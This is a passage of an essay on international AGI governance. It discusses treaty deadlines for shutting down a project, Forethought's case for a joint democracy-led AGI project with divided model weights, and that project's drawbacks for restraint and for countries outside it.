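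Closure terms in the treaty could make a host state's disobedience obvious, though they could not force it to obey. The treaty could list the steps in order, with a date for each. The machines would stop, the founders would seal the weights, and auditors from several countries would count the chips before anyone moved them. If a host missed a date, the other members would not have to argue about whether a seizure had happened. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 called it very important that danger signals be "clear, simple, and vivid", and such signals matter even more when there is less warning.

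### One joint project or several

Forethought tentatively favours a joint project led by democracies over an American government project. Several governments would be better able to stop one leader from using AGI to become a dictator. The joint project would also have more legitimacy and perhaps a larger lead, which would give it time to pause if the AI became dangerous. Compared with regulated private companies, it could reduce racing and keep the weights more secure.

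Forethought also lists disadvantages. Decisions would be slower, which could lead to incompetence or let competitors catch up, and more governments would have access to secrets. Compared with regulated companies, a single project would concentrate power and might reduce innovation. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central institution.

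A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a project with many member states could hardly prevent the technology from spreading, and that this might be enough to rule out such a project. The objection is strongest if every member gets full access. It is weaker against Forethought's plan, which would divide the weights among nine founders, but each new host country would still add a place where someone could steal weights.

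The most important drawback of a joint AGI project, as a means of restraint, is that outsiders could put less pressure on it. If one country were about to build AGI alone, others could threaten it with war or refuse to supply parts for its chips. Forethought concedes that such threats would be somewhat less likely to work against a coalition, which would have more military power and fewer rivals, and could include the whole chip supply chain. A joint project therefore replaces some outside checks with checks among its members. This is worthwhile only if the members' checks work, and with an American majority those checks would depend much more on divided model weights and off-switches than on votes.

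Countries outside the project would have neither the computers nor the models. Forethought proposes offering them a share of the profits and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, in return for keeping to the training limit. But they could not enforce the promise once the project had AGI. Forethought thinks countries that fear a world government could try to steal the weights or attack the data centres before then.
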